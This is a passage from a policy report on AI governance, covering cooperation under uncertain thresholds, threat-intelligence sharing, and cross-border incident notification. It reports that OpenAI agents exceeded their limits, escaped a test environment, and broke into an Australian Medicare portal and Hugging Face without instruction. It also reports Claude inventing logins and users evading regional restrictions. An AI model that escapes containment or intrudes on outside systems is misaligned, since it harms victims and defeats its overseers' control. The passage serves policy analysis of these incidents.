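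By this arithmetic, cooperation should hold only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups were certain to avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The share of students who kept their pledges was 98% with a known threshold, 80% and 55% with these two ranges, and 18% with the widest range. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so the two papers may share some groups.

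Better information can also arrive too late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups started with a wide range of possible thresholds and received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A warning that placed the threshold within 10% of its expected value raised the average chance of avoiding the loss from 42% to 61%, though with only ten groups in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. That warning did clearly increase contributions in the second half of the game. A warning that placed the threshold within 30% made little difference.

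Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that frontier AI has the same weakness, because developers and governments disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others plan to respond. Mengesha adds that cooperation collapses when the consequences are uncertain, but in the 2012 experiment it did not. Disagreement about whether an AI-assisted attack would kill thousands or millions may therefore harm cooperation less than disagreement about which model would make the attack possible. However, the smallest possible loss in that experiment was €10, well above the €6 cost of a fair share. Some governments may doubt that AI will cause a disaster at all, and the experiment did not test that kind of doubt.

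The experiments differ from AI diplomacy in other ways. The students had equal resources and small stakes, and they faced one threshold within a known range. AI may have separate danger points for hacking, fraud and biological weapons, and nobody knows the range for any of them. Governments, unlike the students, can also offer payments or threaten penalties. The theory predicted that students facing the widest range would buy nothing, but they bought about half as much as those who knew the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold.

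The results give good reason to distrust an AI agreement that relies on a shared fear of an unspecified danger point, but they are poor evidence of how much governments would contribute. It is hard to imagine tests that could locate an AI danger point to within 10%. Governments could instead agree on a limit, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. But exceeding a negotiated limit would not automatically cause disaster, so the agreement would need to include penalties.

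Barrett and Dannenberg suggest other ways to make cooperation worthwhile, such as restricting trade with countries that stay out or setting technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them. A shared security standard for AI models might gain value in this way if large customers insisted on it, since a developer that met it once could sell in many countries.

### Two countries or ten

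Only a few countries matter much at the frontier of AI, chiefly the United States and China. In the worked example, two countries need only 40% confidence in each other, compared with 90% when ten must act. Rivalry might keep American and Chinese confidence in each other below 40%, but neither country would also have to worry about eight others.

Small groups are better at enforcing agreements too. If two countries agree to clean up a shared lake and one goes on polluting, the other can credibly threaten to do the same. Barrett's chapter explains that in a large group, countries that retaliate by abandoning the shared effort may mainly hurt themselves. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States stayed out.

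A leading country may find it worthwhile to act alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for states with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. An AI-assisted attack on American banks would cost the United States so much that its government might restrict the most dangerous models without waiting for a treaty. But Blomquist and colleagues caution that separate decisions by great powers can still encourage a race between them.

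Open-weight models limit what a small group of countries can achieve. Because these models trail the best closed models by only months, restrictions in the United States alone would mostly just delay misuse. An agreement that included China might delay it longer, because Chinese companies make some of the closest followers, including DeepSeek's models. That delay would last until a developer in a third country caught up, and nobody knows how long that would take. As more countries became able to produce such a model, the number that would need to agree would grow from two towards ten or twenty.

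Delay is also worth less than prevention. If permanent containment is worth 100 to a country but a half-year delay is worth only 30, giving up 40 for the delay isn't worthwhile, even if every other country is sure to act. But a country should lose much less by holding a model back for six months than by giving it up for good, so short restrictions may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

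### Moving to laxer countries

A country that tightens its rules may push the activity abroad instead of stopping it. Barrett's chapter calls this "trade leakage" in the case of pollution. Cutting emissions raises costs for a country's industry, so production shifts to countries that have not cut theirs. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "regulatory flight" for AI developers that move to places with less burdensome rules. The stricter country then loses business and is still exposed to the risk.

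A developer's threat to leave may influence governments more than actual departures do. Few countries can offer all the data centres, specialised engineers and wealthy customers a frontier developer needs, but a government that fears losing the company may weaken its rules anyway. Mengesha describes regulators as trying to hold developers accountable without driving innovation offshore. If every government makes the same calculation, all may end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

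Offenders have relatively little to move. A scam group needs workers, phones, an internet connection and police who leave it alone. The host country may gain rent, wages and bribes while most of the victims live abroad, so its government has little reason to intervene. Suppose a neighbouring country closes 100 scam groups and 70 reopen across the border. The total falls by only 30, although the neighbour paid for 100 raids. If all 100 reopened, the raids would have achieved nothing. Fraud control would then be a weakest-link problem, in which the result depends on the country with the weakest enforcement rather than on the sum of every country's efforts. It is unlikely that every group would reopen, because moving costs money and breaks up local connections. But some offenders can avoid enforcement without leaving home, by switching to an open-weight model or a reseller in a laxer country.

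The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, dealt with relocation. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 its members agreed to compensate developing countries for the extra cost of complying. Anomaly explains that the trade restrictions took effect once enough countries had signed, which discouraged free riding and assured members that others would join. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts similar pressure on lax countries.

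Copying the Montreal Protocol would be easier for some AI problems than for others. Anomaly argues that the treaty had an advantage over climate agreements because industry had cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals. A country that closes its scam centres likewise gives up little that its lawful economy needs. It would give up more by limiting open-weight models, especially if it has no leading developer. Blomquist and colleagues expect developing countries to worry that safety requirements will slow their growth, as they did about limits on emissions. To win them over, countries with leading developers would probably have to offer something in return, such as guaranteed access to hosted models or money for cyber defence.

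## Sharing intelligence between AI companies and governments

A warning about a hacking group is easy to pass on, and the sender still has it afterwards. Threat intelligence (information about who is attacking, whom they target and how to recognise them) should therefore be one of the easier public goods for countries to supply. But private companies hold much of the evidence of AI misuse in their logs. Whether a ministry in Ukraine or a bank in Peru gets a warning depends largely on what a few teams of investigators at American companies notice and whom they decide to tell.

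### From detection to warning

In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group using its Claude models for espionage. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002; GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its term for actors that abuse AI. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations in several countries and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

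Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for national security risks, told Congress in December 2025 that one of the company's monitoring systems issued an alert within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Homeland Security Committee, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic was enforcing its own usage policy, as no general American law required it to look for hackers among its customers.

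Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the operation reached and closed accounts as it found them. Its contract with users allows this, so the harder decision is when to close them. Closing an account interrupts the attack but alerts the attackers. Leaving it open lets the attack continue but may reveal more victims, which is why an intelligence agency might have watched for longer.

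Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, explained some of the reasons to CyberScoop (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept Chinese office hours and stopped for a Chinese holiday. The hours are weak evidence, since several other countries share China's time zone and anyone can fake a schedule. The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, lists the group under the more cautious label "likely China nexus". No law sets a standard of proof for a company's attribution.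 Companies have followed intelligence agencies in stating a confidence level, but two companies may mean different things by "high".

During the same ten days, Anthropic contacted the authorities and told affected organisations when it thought this appropriate. It also took steps to give technical details to other AI developers with which it had sharing agreements. Apart from duties to report harm by AI systems, which vary by country, a company largely decides whom to tell. Anthropic did not name the authorities or the victims, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic, the US government or anyone else informed the foreign governments among the targets. At the December hearing, a congressman asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for working with the company. Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. Graham does not run threat investigations, so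 this is weak evidence that the department played no part.

Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about two months after it detected the campaign. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and, according to Anthropic's shorter summary with the same title, made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. The estimate covers the attacks but not the work of building the software that directed Claude, which Klein said was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some login details, so people had to check its results. The estimate is probably a reasonable guide to how much routine labour the group saved, which Klein put at the work of about ten people, but it is a poor guide to how much skill the group needed.

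### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's November report left out indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "there's nothing in the report" in terms of usable intelligence. The article *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism and cites a better example, a joint advisory on Chinese espionage in which American and foreign cyber agencies published detailed indicators.

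Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Sharing them privately makes sense because attackers also read public reports and can abandon a server once they see its address in one. But it protects only the organizations that receive the indicators, so a chemical company in Thailand with no agreement could not check whether it was one of the 30.

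Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had really sped up. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice, and suggested they wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was good at coding and at working as an agent.

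The day after publication, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). More evidence would probably not have changed this answer. Two months earlier, in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), another spokesperson had dismissed a joint advisory from several countries' agencies, including Spain's, as politically motivated disinformation. Publishing evidence matters more for third countries, which otherwise have to take an American company's word about a Chinese group.

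### What had changed a year later

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company chose as notable rather than typical. The company published domain names, internet addresses or other indicators for several of these cases, which addresses part of the earlier criticism.

One group, GTG-20006, spied mainly on Ukraine. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, scans and live operations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with others in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but that count includes some that the group may only have planned to attack. In one successful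 intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority.

Anthropic considered its findings consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Unlike with GTG-1002, outsiders could compare Anthropic's findings with another company's. Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on a method the group used to reach hotel guests' devices. Because two companies described the same method, there is little reason to doubt that the attacks happened. Both could still be wrong about who was responsible, especially if one relied on the other's attribution.

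Anthropic was no more specific about notifications than it had been in 2025. It said it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It did not name the North African country or say whether anyone had warned its government.

In one fraud case, Anthropic shared information with other companies that could act on it. A studio in China, which Anthropic labelled GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. It told customers they were talking to real people, but about three in four profiles were Claude playing a character. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep the conversations going. The studio used other developers' models to suggest replies, check photos and make profile pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the other developers how the studio was using their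 models, and gave Apple and Google details that could help them find the apps in their stores. The case study mentions no warning to the customers. Anthropic may not have known who they were, since their accounts were with the apps.

AI companies also receive information from outside. Anthropic removed an account in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group. It linked the user to Politology, the Russian organisation that the Dark Clark operators had often asked ChatGPT about. The user was producing propaganda for a local radio station. Researchers who knew the station could recognise a Russian operation that looked mostly like local journalism to an American company.

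Individual cases reveal little about trends. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic rated 33% of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second six months. It used its own scoring system and included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so some of the increase could reflect better detection of serious attackers.

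The same analysis showed that the language defenders use to warn each other can understate a threat. They commonly describe attacks by listing techniques from MITRE's catalogue. Judged by its list of techniques, GTG-1002 looked much like many medium-risk actors, although Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score of 100. In June 2026 the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and runs them itself. Anthropic was discussing possible changes with MITRE.

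### What each company can see

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish reports on misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly see what people type into their models, while Google and Microsoft also run email services, operating systems and security products, so they can sometimes follow an attack to its victims.

| Company | What it sees besides its own models | Examples of its reporting |
|---|---|---|
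| Anthropic | Little, apart from tips and public sources | GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, both linked to states |
| OpenAI | Little, apart from tips and public sources | Dark Clark, with no Russian agency named as the operator |
| Google | Gmail, Android, its app store and the investigations of its security firm, Mandiant | A 2025 report on the use of its Gemini model by government-backed groups from more than 20 countries |
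| Microsoft | Windows, business email, cloud services and security software | An annual report on digital threats, and the July 2026 report on attacks through hotels |

Combining information from different organizations can be valuable. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed that five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI could close the accounts, and Microsoft already knew the groups from their attacks on its customers.

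The reports are hard to combine, however. Each company chooses its own cases and uses its own names for the attackers, so one group can look like several. Influence operations are somewhat easier to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic both rate them on the same six-point scale. Anthropic rated the Central African operation 4, and OpenAI rated Dark Clark 5.

### The channels

An AI company can often best reach victims it doesn't know through a national cyber agency, such as CISA or Britain's NCSC. The agency can combine the company's logs with secret intelligence, warn organisations at home and contact its counterparts abroad. Several agencies can also issue a joint advisory, which carries more weight than one company's report.

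But governments and companies can share an interest in an accusation. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA accused four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. They said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published similar accusations in its threat report. The Chinese foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". The agencies' support makes the claims more credible, but the accused companies compete with Anthropic, so readers have more reason to want independent evidence here than in the dating app case.

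Computer emergency response teams help organisations in a particular country or industry deal with attacks. Hundreds of them belong to FIRST, an international association founded in 1990. Members commonly label a message by who may see it: red for the named recipients only, amber for the recipient's organisation and its clients, green for the wider security community, and clear for anyone. The labels have no legal force by themselves, but they work because a team that leaks a red message is unlikely to receive another. An American company that spots an attack on a Peruvian ministry can use this network to reach people in Peru whom it has never met.

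AI developers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. One of Anthropic's biological cases suggests why this sharing is needed. A platform serving virologists, some of them at military institutions, got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected developers and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. Sharing warnings can make it harder for such operators to move from one developer to another, but only if the other developers act on them. The Chinese developers of leading open-weight models were not among the forum's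 founders, and Anthropic's accusations make cooperation with them less likely.

At the December hearing, Graham asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" between companies and with the government, like those in sectors such as energy. Companies already brief officials in their home countries. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefed the White House and several congressional committees in one week that April. Anthropic also has agreements with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain, which Graham (2025) described to the committee as voluntary and unpaid. Those agreements cover testing before release, so they do not ensure that either government hears about an attack.

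*Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) describes how Microsoft detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks hours before the Russian invasion in 2022, alerted Kyiv and sent out new protections through its own security product. Microsoft could help quickly because it had both a contact and a way to repair the victims' computers. Anthropic has no comparable way to repair a computer that someone attacks with Claude. Baldoni wants the United States and its European allies to agree on compatible procedures for containing attacks and sharing information.

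Even a good channel for sharing intelligence may be too slow to protect the first victim. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic's investigation of another group, GTG-1002, took ten days. A warning after ten days can still help a victim remove the intruders and change stolen passwords, and help others block the same attackers.

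### Who gets no warning

Outsiders don't know which cases a company leaves out of its threat reports. Publishing a case can show that the company is vigilant, but it also shows that criminals found its product useful, so the company may find it easier to handle an embarrassing case quietly. Governments could require disclosure, but companies might then look less hard for misuse they would have to report.

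A company can also miss misuse of its own model. Attackers sometimes steal a paying customer's access key, so their activity appears to come from the customer. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks this way for about a month and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Other attackers don't use the company's model at all. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that the most capable attackers may choose open-source models, so Anthropic's data probably understates their activity. Victims, internet providers and security firms may still see the attacks, but they may be unable to tell that AI was involved.

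Privacy law limits what companies can keep and share. A user's conversations may contain medical details or information about other people, and most users are not attackers. The European Union's data protection law treats network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but companies may process only what is necessary and must follow further rules when they send data abroad. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some providers may volunteer the contents of customers' messages to the government, with an exception for emergencies that threaten life. How far the act covers chatbots is not settled. Police can demand records through separate legal procedures, but they first have to know that there are relevant records to ask for.

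Deleting data protects users' privacy but destroys evidence. The virologists' platform used a service that retained no data, which hid the content of its requests. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic now keeps queries to its Fable model for 30 days to check for misuse, which may put off some customers. Companies can reduce the conflict between privacy and investigation by sharing internet addresses and account patterns first, and conversations only when a recipient needs them.

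Competition law is a smaller obstacle. Rival companies can usually exchange a list of hostile servers without much risk, but an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like a boycott. The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some privacy, liability and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats such as hacking, but fake dating profiles and propaganda may not count as cyber threats. The protection also depends on Congress renewing the act, which lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. At the House Homeland Security Committee hearing that December, Representative Shri Thanedar warned that it would expire again the next month.

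Some countries have no agency that a foreign company knows or trusts. Their governments may learn of an attack only when the company publishes a report that names their country. Wealthier countries could pay for emergency response teams there, which would also give companies a contact.

Sometimes the government is the one misusing the model. Anthropic found a consultant in Mali using Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform was meant to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks, and the consultant had removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the platform, which runs on locally installed models. The usual official contact for a warning would have been the government that commissioned the system. Malian journalists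 and opposition figures most needed the warning, and Anthropic did not say whether it had tried to reach them.

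## Notifying other countries when an AI system causes harm

In June and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. One target was an Australian government website, and OpenAI told the government about the intrusion almost three months later.

### What OpenAI and Australia knew, and when

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords.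 According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company said the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products.

Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, listed three government systems besides the Medicare portal as potentially compromised. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says the model reached all four.

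The other case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into it. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had seen models escaping their isolated test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in for several days. OpenAI disclosed it in July, then found the Medicare breach by searching its older records for similar behaviour.

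| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models escape OpenAI's test environment | OpenAI |
| 19 June | An agent breaches the Medicare portal | Apparently nobody |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI discloses it later that month | OpenAI after several days, then the public |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the Medicare breach | OpenAI |
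| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | Still only OpenAI |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check | That team |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | Australia's cyber specialists |
| About 19 September | Word reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | The government |
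| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach at the United Nations | The public |

The email arrived 83 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently took 54 days to learn what its agent had done, then another 29 to tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said that it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

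Australia was slow too. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing in it, but Services Australia did not ask the company for details until 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

### What the UN panel concluded

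On 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face case. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory. The agents had a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

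Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel's brief treats the break-in mainly as a problem with the model, when a company had failed to supervise its own tests. They want more attention to ordinary corporate liability. The press release does call neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", so they and the panel differ partly in emphasis. But the criticism has force, because OpenAI had seen models escape in May and carried on. A company can be at fault for that whether or not anyone understands why the agents behaved as they did.

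The panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, also points out that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every emerging pattern. This is a different reason to report from the one in the Medicare case, where Services Australia needed a quick, private warning so that it could close a hole. Researchers looking for patterns can wait weeks, but they need many reports, including those of near misses. A system designed for one of these purposes may work badly for the other.

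### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out how to comply and adds deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
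|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same |
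| California's SB 53 | Chiefly deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |

None of these rules requires anyone to tell a government outside the EU or the United States. Under the AI Act, EU members share information with each other, and the European Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. California's officials may pass reports to the federal government. Under both arrangements, a country like Australia is told only if officials elsewhere choose to tell it.

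The Medicare breach would probably not have met California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, in which case OpenAI would have had until about 17 August to tell the AI Office in Brussels. The AI Office could have known about the breach more than three weeks before the Australian agency did, with no duty to pass the information on.

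Even Europe's rules may miss incidents of this kind. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Constantin reports doubts about whether the rules cover even the model that OpenAI blamed. The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, but a developer may test a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. This gap matters because an unreleased model can be more capable than any on sale and, as in the Medicare case, have fewer safeguards.

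A regulator that hears of an incident can at least ask questions. *Hugging-Face-Hack* (Stegmüller) reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about the incidents in their cybersecurity tests. Australia had no equivalent law. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds deep flaws in both the American regulatory structures and the developers' security.

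### How countries report disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, have the most detailed procedure for warning other countries.

1. A clinic or laboratory tells its national health authorities about something unusual.

2. The authorities assess an urgent report within 48 hours. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

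3. If the answer to at least two of these is yes, the government notifies the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox, require notification in every case. Each country keeps a contact office that the WHO can reach at any time.

4. The WHO passes on what other governments need in order to respond, in confidence if necessary. If it hears of an outbreak from another source, it can ask the government to confirm it and expect a first reply within 24 hours.

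The four questions let governments report an event before they know exactly what it is, such as a cluster of strange pneumonia cases caused by an unidentified virus. AI needs similar questions because incidents are hard to define in advance. Mengesha points out that AI harms often lack the clear categories of nuclear accidents or outbreaks, citing the example of a cyberattack that goes on to disable safety controls at a biology laboratory. Asking how unusual an event is and whether it could spread would catch more cases than a list of reportable harms, which would always miss some.

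But the WHO cannot fine a government for failing to report, and other governments sometimes punish one that does. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Likewise, if a country reported an AI incident at one of its companies, other governments might restrict that company's products. Even if the restrictions were justified, they could make officials less willing to report the next incident.

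### How countries report nuclear accidents

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government then admitted the accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force by the end of October.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, where the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the notice on. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply any information that would help others limit the damage. Every member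 names a contact point and must answer an affected country's questions promptly.

The convention sets no deadline in hours, and the country responsible judges for itself whether a release is significant enough to report. However, a government that hides an accident will probably be found out, because radiation reaches its neighbours' detectors. An AI convention would lack this advantage. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing for 84 days, until it opened OpenAI's email. A government or company that expects nobody to notice an incident has much less reason to report it, so an AI convention would have to rely more on inspections, whistleblowers and penalties for failing to report.

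Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public and each other, in familiar terms, how serious an event is. The scale runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Officials rate an event on its effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed, and the highest rating counts. They can rate an event up to 3 for failed protections alone, even if no radiation escapes.

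This last feature would suit AI well. The escape that OpenAI saw in late May perhaps hurt nobody, but it showed that a layer of protection had failed. The tenfold steps would be harder to copy, because engineers can measure a release of radiation but nobody has a common unit for stolen identity records and disabled water pumps. Ratings also change as facts come in. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 and took a month to raise it to 7, so delaying an early warning until an event has been rated would be unwise.

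### The Medicare case under a health-style rule

Even if the United States and Australia had both joined an AI agreement copied directly from the health regulations, it would not have worked. Those regulations mostly put the duty to notify on the country where an event happens, and Australia didn't know that anything had happened. The duty would have to fall on the developer's country, and American law would have to require the developer to tell the US government first, say within 24 hours.

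OpenAI documented the breach by 12 August, so the American government would have heard by 13 August and had until 15 August to assess the report. The breach was unusual and had already crossed a border, so the answer to two of the assessment questions would have been yes, although an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment might have argued that a statistics portal was too trivial to count. Notice would have reached Australia by 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI's email did.

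The notice would also have gone to an office where somebody was checking for messages. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw after the email arrived. At the same pace, it would have confirmed the flaw by 21 August instead of 15 September, and the prime minister's office could have known about a month earlier than it did. During that month, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Earlier notice would have been a real benefit, but the rule would not have prevented the breach or shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found it. If an agent were still active in a hospital's network, the same rule could matter far more, and three or four days might be too slow.

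Much of the gain is possible without the American government. It makes sense for a clinic to report a virus through national authorities and the WHO, because it cannot know which country the virus will reach next, but OpenAI knew whose portal its agent had entered. A duty on developers to tell the victim and the victim's national cyber agency within, say, three days of discovery would have got the news to Australia by 15 August. Australia could impose that duty by law on companies that do business there, and Information Age reports that the breach has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A country with a smaller market would have less leverage, and its best hope might be a rule in the developer's country that also protects foreign victims.

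A rule that covered near misses might have achieved more, because the reporting period would have begun in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare breach. OpenAI accepts that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It is less clear that doing so would have protected Medicare, because the agent in that breach was researching health spending rather than taking a hacking test.

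Governments could receive too many reports to review carefully. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a million involved an agent trying something it shouldn't, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and a small government office could easily overlook an important one. Governments could reduce the load by requiring an urgent report only when an agent reaches a computer outside the company, and a monthly summary of everything else.

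Companies also have legal reasons to avoid reporting early. Victims and prosecutors may later use an early report as an admission, even though the company made it before knowing the facts. American aviation regulators partly address this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Tucker and colleagues would presumably worry about extending this leniency to AI companies, with good reason, because it could excuse the negligence that caused the incident. A narrower protection seems better. The law could bar courts from using the report itself as evidence, keep the company liable for what it did, and penalize late reporting.

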